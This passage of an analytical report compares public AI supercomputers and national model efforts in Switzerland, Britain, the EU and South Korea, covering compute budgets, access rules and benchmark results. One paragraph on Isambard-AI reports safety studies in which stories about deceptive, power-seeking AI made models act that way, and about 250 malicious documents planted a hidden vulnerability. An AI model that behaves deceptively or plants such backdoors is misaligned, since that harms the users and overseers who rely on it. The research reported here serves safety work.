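After a restart, a network fault cut training speed roughly tenfold, and engineers found the cause sooner because they had diagnosed similar faults in 2025. The team also made new, fairly ordinary mistakes. The text collection was scattered across personal directories with no central list, so the team first trained the smaller model without its best English text, mathematics and code, and then discarded that run.

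Sharing the machine disrupted training more this time. For about two weeks, another project needed all of Alps, and Apertus could train only at night and on weekends. Scheduling gaps and failures split the longest phase of the 70-billion-parameter run into 65 pieces averaging about seven hours each. Utilization over all the run's logged hours was about 16% by the rule of thumb.

The team also stopped training the larger model at half the planned number of tokens, to free servers for the next Apertus pretraining project. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason the larger model understands images and sound little better than the smaller one. The other reason they give is that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters, was probably too low in the original run.

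CSCS allocated 9 million accelerator-hours to the project, and the logged training runs for both models used roughly 2 million. That 2 million excludes post-training, evaluation, test runs and idle time. The ratio may differ at a leading laboratory, but it fits the earlier estimate that the final run is a minor part of the compute a model needs. Even a single run using all 9 million hours at 30% utilization would have performed just under 10^25 FLOP.

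### How good the models are

Xu and colleagues compare Apertus with open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen, and with other fully open models, such as OLMo and K2-V2. Developers of fully open models, including Apertus, also publish their training data and methods. The table gives scores in percent for some of the larger models, without the optional mode in which a model reasons at length before answering.

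| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 75.0 | 89.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 96.2 |
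| Advanced science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 74.3 |

Apertus 1.5 is much better than its predecessor and follows instructions about as well as strong rivals. A score of 32% on the four-choice science test is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Reasoning at length helps less than one might hope. The larger Apertus scores 21.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when reasoning at length, compared with 78.8% for OLMo's reasoning version. Apertus does best on languages and culture. The 8-billion-parameter model beats comparable models by a wide margin at translating German into varieties of Romansh, a Swiss minority language.

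Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, almost two years before Apertus 1.5. The two models have the same number of parameters and were trained on similar amounts of text, so they took similar amounts of compute. Llama still scores higher on 17 of the 19 tests in the main comparison, and a shortage of training compute cannot explain the gap. Apertus 1.5 is therefore more than a year behind the best public models and does not count as near-frontier.

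### The effect of the data rules

Stricter rules on data could explain part of the gap. The team used only openly available material and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. It applied these opt-outs retroactively, so if a site had opted out in January 2025, the team also removed pages that others had collected from it as far back as 2013. Developers of other models usually respect opt-outs only at the time of collection, if at all. The team also excluded paywalled sources and works with overly restrictive licenses, and it changed the training objective so that the model would not memorize passages word for word.

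The opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. Publishers of carefully edited text may be more likely to opt out, in which case the share of useful material lost is higher than these percentages. If the missing pages were typical of the web, the loss should hardly matter.

Two comparisons point to other causes for much of the gap. OLMo's developers also publish their training data, and their model beats Apertus in mathematics, programming and science with fewer than half as many parameters. This comparison is imperfect because OLMo's data may include sites that Apertus excluded. Comparing the two Apertus versions gives better evidence. The team kept its data rules and still raised the mathematics score from 34% to 64% by using newer data and much more post-training, including reinforcement learning, which the first version lacked.

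The Swiss pretrained Apertus from scratch, but the newer post-training also made it more dependent on foreign companies closer to the frontier. To teach the model to reason, the team generated worked solutions with Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and MiniMax M2.7, which are Chinese and American open-weight models. Apertus 1.5's answers sometimes name another company as its developer, and Xu and colleagues suspect that text from other models is the reason.

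### What a larger run on Alps would take

Apertus is good evidence that a public research center can train one model on thousands of accelerators while other scientists use the same machine. It also suggests that Alps is big enough to train a more ambitious model. By the earlier estimate, matching a year-old frontier model takes about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The 6,000 accelerators in the machine-learning cluster could supply that much compute in five to six months at 20% utilization. But the estimate assumes the leading developers' latest methods, and nothing in the Swiss team's results so far suggests that it has them.

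A frontier-scale run of 10^26 FLOP would keep 4,096 accelerators busy for almost four years at the pace of the 90-day estimate. All 10,752 would need about a year and a half, if efficiency did not fall further beyond 4,096. CSCS would have to turn away all other users for that whole period, whereas it gave Alps to another project for two weeks in the middle of training Apertus 1.5.

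## Britain: who gets time on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is Britain's largest public AI machine. It cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 GH200 chips, the same kind CSCS uses, and is about half the size of Alps. Around a thousand projects have shared it, and the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports more than 4,000 users in its first year. Even if every chip had run for every hour of that year, the average project would have had the equivalent of less than nine hours on the whole machine.

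Isambard-AI is the main part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a network of public machines for universities, public bodies and smaller companies. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* also lists Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel accelerators. The government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Zenith at Cambridge instead of Dawn. A £750 million machine should open in Edinburgh by 2030, according to RCR Wireless News' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026).

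The government plans to expand the network twentyfold by 2030, but a minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that Isambard-AI had gained no chips between its launch and April 2026 (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Twenty Isambard-AIs would have about 109,000 GH200s, with less than half the estimated computing power of OpenAI's Abilene site at the end of 2025. The British chips would also be spread across at least three cities.

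*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey study, compares Isambard-AI with a single frontier training cluster by electricity use. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 130 to 180 megawatts, 25 to 35 times as much. Electricity use understates the gap in computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. If the 100,000 accelerators were GB200s, like those at Abilene, the cluster would have about 46 times Isambard-AI's computing power.

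Isambard-AI is still big enough for some ambitious training. At 30% utilization, all 5,448 accelerators would take 72 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and almost two years to perform 10^26. Matching a year-old frontier model, which takes about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP with the latest methods, would occupy the whole machine for about four months. No access route offers a team close to that much computing time.

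### How much time a project can get

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, awards much of Isambard-AI's computing time through open competitions. It measures awards in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour, and Isambard-AI has about 47.7 million a year before subtracting time lost to repairs. The Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million government program that backs British AI start-ups, awards time separately.

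| Route | Largest award (GPU-hours) | Period | Equivalent time on all of Isambard-AI | Training compute at 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for first-time users | 10,000 | 3 months | 2 hours | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Rapid Access, for smaller companies | 20,000 | 3 months | 4 hours | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Innovator, closed in January 2026 | 150,000 | 6 months | 28 hours | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
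| Sovereign AI, for start-ups | 1,000,000 | Not stated | 8 days | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| AI open access | 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | 11 days | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The last row comes from UKRI's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. Researchers and developers from British universities, companies and public bodies could apply for 50,000 GPU-hours or more. The maximum would keep about 320 accelerators running continuously for six months, or 160 for a year. That would be enough to train a model with 15 billion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, but it is less than a quarter of the GPU-hours that the Swiss team used to train its 70-billion-parameter model.

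UKRI sets usage quotas over the life of each project to keep access predictable for everyone, and these probably prevent a team from spending its award in one short burst on most of the machine. The call had a total budget of 8 million GPU-hours, about 17% of Isambard-AI's yearly total, which would cover five projects at the maximum award or 160 at the minimum. The maximum has risen since an earlier UKRI call, which had the same total budget across Isambard-AI and Dawn but capped awards at 1 million GPU-hours.

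The selection process is designed for many medium-sized research projects. Applicants review up to five of one another's proposals, and UKRI sorts the results into three tiers. It gives the top tier priority and may draw lots among proposals that have passed the quality threshold. The priority areas are fusion, materials, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Reviewers also want evidence that a team has used accelerators before and cannot make progress without more. For the Innovator route, UKRI expected teams to have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award first. It treated other teams' first month as a trial and withheld the full award until the planned use had proved feasible and scalable. Another UKRI call allowed a single top-up of 50% for projects that had used over 90% of their time. A top-up of that size would bring the largest award to 2.1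 million GPU-hours, about a third of what Apertus took.

Subsidy law also requires companies to pay part of their projects' costs. For experimental development, free computing time can cover at most 45% of a small company's eligible project costs. At $3 per GPU-hour, 1.4 million hours are worth $4.2 million, so the company would have to spend at least another $5.1 million. A start-up without wealthy investors could win the computing time and be unable to use it.

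However, UKRI and the ministry responsible reserve the right to pause any project so that high-priority work and "urgent national requirements" can use the machine. The government could therefore clear Isambard-AI for a national training run without rewriting the rules of the open access call, but it would have to decide that one model was worth more than the interrupted work.

### Who uses the machine

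The government does not appear to publish how computing time on Isambard-AI is divided among universities, start-ups, ministries and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models. Isambard's published grant terms require support for research that reduces the risks of frontier AI and for universities, non-profit research organizations and public bodies, but set no percentages.

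In March 2026, start-ups' access was worth about £20 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. At $3 per GPU-hour and $1.30 to the pound, that would buy nearly 9 million hours. The government doubled the allocation in June, which would bring it to more than a third of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. The true share could be quite different from this rough estimate, because officials may have valued an hour at another price and some of the time may be on the Cambridge machine.

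Demand is far higher. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, requesting a total of over 67 million GPU-hours. Granting them all would occupy the entire machine for about seventeen months. The hours are free, so some applicants probably asked for more than they needed, but the University of Bristol reports that every call so far has been oversubscribed.

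The university's published examples give some idea of how projects differ in size. A team that adapted an Nvidia weather model to map British air pollution used one server with eight accelerators for two days, or 384 GPU-hours. Researchers in Manchester and London used 50,000 GPU-hours to pretrain and fine-tune more than 600 financial forecasting models. UK-LLM, which trains language models from scratch for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, has used over half a million. The largest named award went to Prima Mente, a company working on blood tests for dementia, which received 1 million GPU-hours, only about 2% of the machine's yearly total.

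The reported figures for Prima Mente's new model, Pleiades 2, are hard to reconcile with its computing award. The university describes the model as having 100 billion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens. If the model used all its parameters for every token, training would take 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 45 times what 1 million GPU-hours supply at 30% utilization. The figures fit if only about 2 billion parameters are active for each token, or if the 80 trillion tokens are the size of the data collection and the model trained on a small part of it. The reported figures are therefore not enough to establish that Isambard-AI has hosted a training run nearly half the size of the frontier-scale yardstick.

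The AI Security Institute has used the machine to study how training data affects a model's behavior. With Geodesic Research, a safety research group, it trained language models from scratch on data that included invented stories and articles about AI. Stories about deceptive, power-seeking AI made the models more likely to behave that way, and favorable ones had the opposite effect even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. Another study, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden vulnerability in models of widely different sizes. Such experiments require control over pretraining, so researchers cannot do them on a finished model from abroad. But the experiments need many comparable runs, which suit a shared machine better than one enormous run would.

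### Lumen Sovereign

Lumen Sovereign is the British project that sounds most like a national frontier model. The London start-up Cosine is building it for banks, defense companies and other organizations that cannot send sensitive data abroad. Cosine was one of six start-ups that received AIRR time in April 2026, according to IFA Magazine's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. In June it announced a coalition that includes BT, HSBC, BAE Systems, Lloyds and NatWest. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members signed memoranda of understanding to help shape the model's uses, which is a lighter commitment than a contract to buy it.

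Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) calls the project Britain's "first fully sovereign frontier AI model" and says it has 500,000 GPU-hours. That equals less than four days on all of Isambard-AI, or about 1% of its yearly hours. At 30% utilization, it is 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/190 of the frontier-scale yardstick. The Swiss team used more compute than Cosine's total just to continue pretraining the larger Apertus model. Cosine's hours have to cover both pretraining and post-training. About a third are reserved for software engineering, and the rest are for uses such as cybersecurity testing and money-laundering investigations.

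Cosine gives no parameter count. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* says only that the model is new, has many parameters and uses a mixture-of-experts design.

Accounts conflict on what Cosine will build its model from. IT Brief UK reports that Cosine is not adapting an open-source model, while Cosine says it will "upcycle" a proven mixture-of-experts architecture to a larger size. Upcycling normally means copying parts of a trained model to make a bigger one, then training that further. Cosine also plans "continual pre-training" and a step to recover the model's ability to follow instructions, which both imply that a trained model already exists. That model could be an earlier one of Cosine's, which would reconcile the two accounts, but the announcement does not name it.

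The compute budget also makes training from scratch unlikely. For example, 500,000 GPU-hours would train a model with 30 billion active parameters on about 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of what Apertus was trained on, and leave nothing for post-training. Starting from a good base model makes more sense for building a capable coding assistant. The result could be useful to a bank that has to keep its data on its own premises, but it would not show that Britain can pretrain a frontier model.

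Cosine aimed to finish Lumen Sovereign by late 2026. In July, when Vodafone's business arm joined the coalition, Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* still described the model as in development. Cosine does not appear to have released it by early December, so there are no public test results. Whatever its quality, Lumen Sovereign is a poor test of whether Britain would give Isambard-AI to one team, because the government has not been asked to give up much of the machine.

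### What Britain is buying

The UK government's stated aims allow for a national model but do not require one. In the foreword to the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the technology secretary writes that countries with world-class computing "will shape the future of AI, not just consume it". The government says the Sovereign AI Unit's purpose is to help promising companies start in Britain, grow quickly and compete globally. Neither aim specifies how capable a British model should be.

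Two institutes close to British policy advise against trying to match the leading AI developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) argues that Britain lacks the scale and capital to lead at the frontier and should set up a national laboratory for open-source AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, favors a medium-sized open-weight model in its November 2026 roadmap. If medium-sized means something like the larger Apertus model, Isambard-AI could pretrain it in about 46 days of full use. That is more than four times the largest award now on offer, so even this model would need a new access route.

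Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar judgment from a security perspective. In their view, Britain is buying talent, national models for particular needs, and the ability to run models at home and evaluate them. It is not buying parity with the frontier, and they note that its official documents do not claim that it is. They argue that frontier training costs rise every year and that money alone cannot buy the leading laboratories' experience. A state that mainly fears losing access to foreign models can instead store open-weight ones and keep enough accelerators to run them.

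The access rules support most of this judgment, but not the part about running models. UKRI's access routes are for research and development, and the grant terms define Isambard-AI's purpose in the same way. A ministry that lost its foreign AI supplier would have no standing right to run its daily services there, and Britain has not yet reserved any of the machine as a fallback. The hardware would probably be sufficient, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, little more than 1% of Isambard-AI's total.

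Supporters of domestic training have a good reply about dependence. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* presents Lumen Sovereign as part of the answer to the loss of access to American models in June 2026. Stored weights cannot be recalled, but they become outdated, and a foreign company or government can withhold the next version. A country that can train its own models does not depend on that decision. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that a determined state can always build last year's model. Anthropic's later disclosure strengthens the point because it suggests that a model close to the frontier takes less compute than many outsiders had assumed.

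The reply works only for a team with up-to-date methods and most of the machine. Matching a year-old frontier model would take nearly 16 million GPU-hours, about twice the total available through the open access call, and a competent team can still fall far short for reasons other than compute, as the Apertus team did. Britain would also have to repeat the effort. If the leaders' training runs grow fourfold a year, a run that would take four months on Isambard-AI today would take sixteen months a year later, and the Edinburgh machine may not open until 2030.

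## The European Union: one large machine, many smaller sites

Germany's JUPITER, a public machine at the Jülich research center near Aachen, is more than four times the size of Isambard-AI. It opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 GH200s, the chips that Alps and Isambard-AI also use. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments, paid half the cost, and Germany paid the rest. At 30% utilization, the whole machine would take about 28 days to match a year-old frontier model (1.7 × 10^25 FLOP) and 163 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. At 20%, the Apertus team's average with overheads included, the first would take 41 days and the second eight months.

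Older EuroHPC machines are much smaller than JUPITER. MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona has 4,480 H100-class accelerators, and LUMI in Finland has roughly 12,000 AMD accelerators with about the same combined peak speed. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists one other system in JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque in France. Even JUPITER is a small part of the computing in Europe. It draws less than 20 megawatts, while Europe 2031 projects that the continent's AI data centers will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

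### What a large run needs from a cluster

A large run needs a fast network as well as fast chips, as CSCS learned from Alps. Bandwidth per accelerator determines how long the copies of a model take to combine their adjustments after each batch. Suppose engineers split each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model over 32 accelerators, the minimum for Apertus. Each accelerator then holds about 4.4 gigabytes of adjustments, at two bytes per parameter, and must send roughly twice that. JUPITER's links carry 200 gigabits a second per accelerator, so the exchange takes about 0.35 seconds, which is tolerable because an Apertus training step took nearly six seconds at top speed. With 10-gigabit links, the exchange would take seven seconds and could more than double the length of each step.

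The network's layout determines which accelerators can use that speed at the same time. JUPITER's Nvidia InfiniBand network divides the machine into groups of roughly 1,000 accelerators, with full speed inside each group and fewer links between groups. This suits training because the heaviest traffic is among accelerators that share one copy of the model, and a copy usually fits inside a group. Nvidia's AI software also supports InfiniBand directly, which should spare Jülich some of the trouble CSCS had with Slingshot.

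Faults become harder to manage as a run uses more chips. If a job on 4,096 accelerators fails every four hours, and failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a job on all of JUPITER would fail every 41 minutes. Saving the model every 24 minutes, as the Swiss team did, would lose an average of 12 minutes of work per failure. Adding a ten-minute restart to each failure would waste more than half the run's time. Saving every four minutes and restarting in five would cut the waste to about a sixth.

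Such frequent saves require fast storage. The full training state of a model with 500 billion parameters is about 7 terabytes, assuming 14 bytes per parameter. JUPITER has about 21 petabytes of flash storage that can write about 2 terabytes a second, so a save would take a few seconds if no other job were using the storage. Other jobs will be using it unless one team has the whole machine. Getting the whole machine for a month would require agreement from both EuroHPC, which allocates the EU's half of the computing time, and the German bodies that allocate the other half.

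### The AI Factories and LUMI-AI

Most of EuroHPC's sites are far smaller. Its AI Factories each combine a supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion, plus 13 "antennas" that connect users elsewhere to a Factory. European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU* puts the first seven projects at €1.5 billion. If the two totals cover the same kinds of spending, the other twelve average about €90 million each.

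HammerHAI, the Factory in Stuttgart, mainly serves start-ups and small firms. Faye (2026), in *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in*, reports that it is still waiting for its new system, which will use Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and draw about 700 kilowatts. That would power around 400 chips, equivalent to perhaps 1,000 H100s. At 30% utilization, HammerHAI would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. In Galicia, the 1HealthAI Factory has a budget of $97 million for work on human, animal and environmental health. CNAS lists neither the type nor the number of its accelerators.

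LUMI-AI is the Factory machine most likely to rival JUPITER. EuroHPC ordered it in August 2026 from Bull, a supercomputer maker owned by the French state, for €387.8 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that the machine will use AMD's MI430X accelerators and Bull's own BXI network, and that installation will begin in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC pays half of the cost, and Finland, the host, shares the other half with Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland.

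Stanciuc gives no accelerator count, but LUMI-AI should have about ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI. If that compares 16-bit speeds on both machines, LUMI-AI would equal about 46,000 H100s. If it compares 8-bit speeds on the new machine with 16-bit speeds on the old one, LUMI-AI would equal closer to 23,000. The staff in Finland already know AMD's chips well, but BXI is a different network from LUMI's Slingshot. They should expect months of repairs like those at CSCS.

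The table rates each system for training one large model.

| | JUPITER | LUMI-AI | HammerHAI | Gigafactory, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State in December 2026 | Working | Ordered | Waiting for hardware | No winner selected |
| Size in H100s | 24,000 | 23,000–46,000 (estimate) | 1,000 (estimate) | At least 25,000 or 40,000 |
| Bandwidth per accelerator | Good | Unknown | Probably good | Unknown |
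| Network layout | Good | Unknown | Undemanding at this size | Unknown |
| Storage | Good, but shared | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fault recovery | Hard at full size | Hard at full size | Manageable | Hard at full size |
| Long reservations | Need EU and German consent | Need consent of EuroHPC and six countries | Conflict with its purpose | Depend on the operator's other customers |

### Who gets the computing time

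EuroHPC has separate access routes for scientists and AI companies. Scientists can apply for small benchmark and development awards, for Regular Access, or for Extreme Scale Access, which is meant for the biggest projects and lasts a year. Under rules introduced in 2025, companies new to supercomputing can get up to 5,000 GPU-hours through the Playground route, and more experienced ones can get up to 50,000 through the Fast Lane. Using all of JUPITER, a company would use up the maximum Playground award in about 12 minutes and the maximum Fast Lane award in about two hours. Larger requests go through the Large Scale route, where experts review them.

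One of the largest awards for language models came from a separate competition, the 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge, which gave four companies 8 million computing hours to share. Tilde, a Latvian company, used 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI to train TildeOpen, a model for European languages. A group of European universities and companies received Extreme Scale time on MareNostrum 5 for its EuroLLM model. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which operates MareNostrum 5, used it to train ALIA-40B for the Spanish government.

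| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Time on all of JUPITER at 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 14 hours |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22 billion | 4 trillion | 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 21 hours |
| ALIA-40B | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 days |

All three runs were smaller than the training run for the larger Apertus model, which would have taken ten days on JUPITER. As in Switzerland, a center that operates its own machine did the biggest run, while an outside team has to compete for hours. Matching a year-old frontier model would use around 8% of JUPITER's roughly 210 million GPU-hours a year, compared with a third of Isambard-AI's. EuroHPC and Germany could give one team that much and still keep the machine open to science for most of the year.

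At least one German project, the federally funded language model Soofi, is training elsewhere. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, it uses a private data center that Deutsche Telekom opened in Munich in February 2026. Telekom spent about €1 billion on the first stage, sold all the capacity within months, and is now doubling the number of chips.

### The gigafactories

The EU plans to build larger machines as AI gigafactories, privately operated data centers whose computing time governments promise to buy. Their legal basis is Council Regulation 2026/150, in force since January 2026. EuroHPC opened the call for bids in July. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* gives the funding and possible host countries for the two sizes.

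| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects sought | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum processors, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum processors, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Possible hosts | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
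| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

In its non-binding June slides, EuroHPC JU counted these processors in H100-equivalents. On that basis, a medium gigafactory would start at about JUPITER's size. A large one at full size would have about 40% of the computing power of OpenAI's Abilene site in December 2025, but could still perform 10^26 FLOP in 39 days. EuroHPC expects to select winners in early 2027 and allows them up to 18 months to begin operating. Expansion could take another year, so a full-size gigafactory is unlikely before 2029.

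Governments pay nothing until the machines run. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation allowed governments to fund construction directly or to guarantee purchases of computing time, but the tender uses only the purchase option. The EU's commitment cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match it. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase. A further €4 billion for expansion depends on a budget it has yet to adopt. Private partners must raise the rest before they receive any public revenue, and the Commission estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion.

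To fill the remaining capacity, operators may sign up large foreign cloud companies, which can keep control of the services they run there. Much of a gigafactory's computing time could therefore go to American companies' work. Even so, the public share would be substantial. For a medium project, €200 million of EU and national money would buy about 77 million GPU-hours at $3 an hour, nearly five times as many as it takes to match a year-old frontier model. But governments have other uses in mind. France says its €100 million is for its public administrations' future needs, including research and hospitals.

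Interest has weakened since the EU first asked for proposals in 2025. The European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) reports proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, but the respondents had committed no money. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission postponed the November deadline in October 2026 after receiving no bids. Bidders often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids alone proves little. The later extension for medium projects is more worrying because governments needed the time to complete their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

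Potential bidders also object to the terms. Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that public purchases would fill at most 10–15% of a gigafactory's capacity, while the operator would have to keep 60% available for the public sector. He said Telekom's investors could not finance that at present. Höttges has an interest in better terms, but Telekom's Munich site suggests that German companies buy computing time when the offer suits them. *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos left the construction company Hochtief's consortium just as the deadline for large projects arrived.

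Other groups have announced bids or are still preparing them. In Spain, Telefónica, the construction group ACS and Banco Santander planned to hold 47% of a company that would build at Móra la Nova (Revista Ejecutivos, *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría*, 2026). Portugal has a project at the port of Sines. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan by Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. As of early December 2026, EuroHPC had not selected a winner for either size, and no gigafactory existed.

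### One site or many

One reason to spread machines out is that some users need help with them. According to Faye, Bastian Koller, who runs the Stuttgart center, said in a broadcast interview that some start-ups know what they want, while others want to experiment and need help. HammerHAI gives each customer a regular contact person, and a small firm can get more from that than from a distant machine it does not know how to use. Having several sites also gives some protection against a local failure, such as the storm that interrupted cooling at Alps. Spreading machines out reduces performance only slightly for inference, fine-tuning and small experiments.

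Spreading sites across countries also helps to raise money. Member states must tie their gigafactory pledges to a specific host country, and EuroHPC JU explained before the call that a country whose project loses does not have to pay for anyone else's. A government willing to fund a machine at home may refuse to fund one abroad. This resistance has limits, since five countries are helping to pay for LUMI-AI in Finland.

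The main argument for concentrating computing power at one site is that it supports large training runs. At LUMI-AI's price, the €2.6 billion for AI Factories would buy nearly seven LUMI-AI machines, together equivalent to 150,000 to 310,000 H100s. If they were connected at one site, they would be roughly comparable to Abilene at the end of 2025. This comparison overstates what the EU gave up, because the €2.6 billion also pays for staff and services. But nineteen Factories in different cities cannot replace such a site without low-communication training.

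The gigafactory rules are meant to combine the two approaches. In its June slides, EuroHPC JU allowed bids with several sites but required at least one site to have 75,000 processors or more. The Nordic-Baltic group would therefore need a site that large, however it divides the rest. Open Future questions whether European developers will need machines of this size, and the models trained so far support its doubt. The team behind ALIA-40B used less compute than JUPITER can supply in a week, so a bigger machine would not by itself produce a stronger European model. For the next few years, Europe's best chance of a near-frontier public model is probably to give a team with up-to-date methods a month on JUPITER.

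## South Korea and India: chips, people, data and know-how

European teams have used only a small part of the compute that JUPITER can supply, so a lack of accelerators may not be what holds national models back. South Korea offers a good test of this because, since 2025, its government has had several teams train large models at the same time, under the same rules and with similar compute, and has then ranked the results. India has instead offered tens of thousands of subsidized accelerators to many developers at once.

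### The Korean contest

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes it as a tournament. Fifteen consortia applied. The five chosen that August were led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained, and to give the eliminated teams' resources to those still competing. According to Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model*, the goal is a domestically controlled model with at least 95% of the benchmark performance of the world's leading models.

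In the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It spent roughly $45 million on data for all the teams to share, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts. It also gave each team about $2 million to buy more data and offered each about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, which only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million, which is what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a little over three days.

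### What counts as training from scratch

The project's guidelines require teams to design and pretrain their models in South Korea. In January 2026 the ministry removed Naver Cloud from the contest under this rule and NC AI for finishing last, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported. Naver had used encoders from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Encoders are separate networks that turn images or sound into a form the language model can process.

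The ministry had not made clear which open-source parts teams could use until after they submitted their models. It then explained that foreign designs were allowed, but each team had to train every component itself from fresh weights. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the ministry refused to reinstate the company. The vacant place went to Motif Technologies, a small company that had failed to qualify the previous August. According to DigitalToday, Motif had from February to July to develop its model.

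The clarified rule gives South Korea control over the finished weights but still leaves the teams free to borrow most of the methods. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that about 2.3% of the model's parameters started with values from the company's previous model. LG AI Research went further and enlarged its own earlier model to more than three times its size, using the upcycling method that Cosine plans to use in Britain. Neither company reused foreign weights. But SK Telecom and Upstage both trained partly on synthetic text from open models, and SK Telecom's design uses the Chinese company DeepSeek's published attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones.

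### How much compute the teams used

The best-documented run is SK Telecom's A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts model from January 2026 with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. It was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

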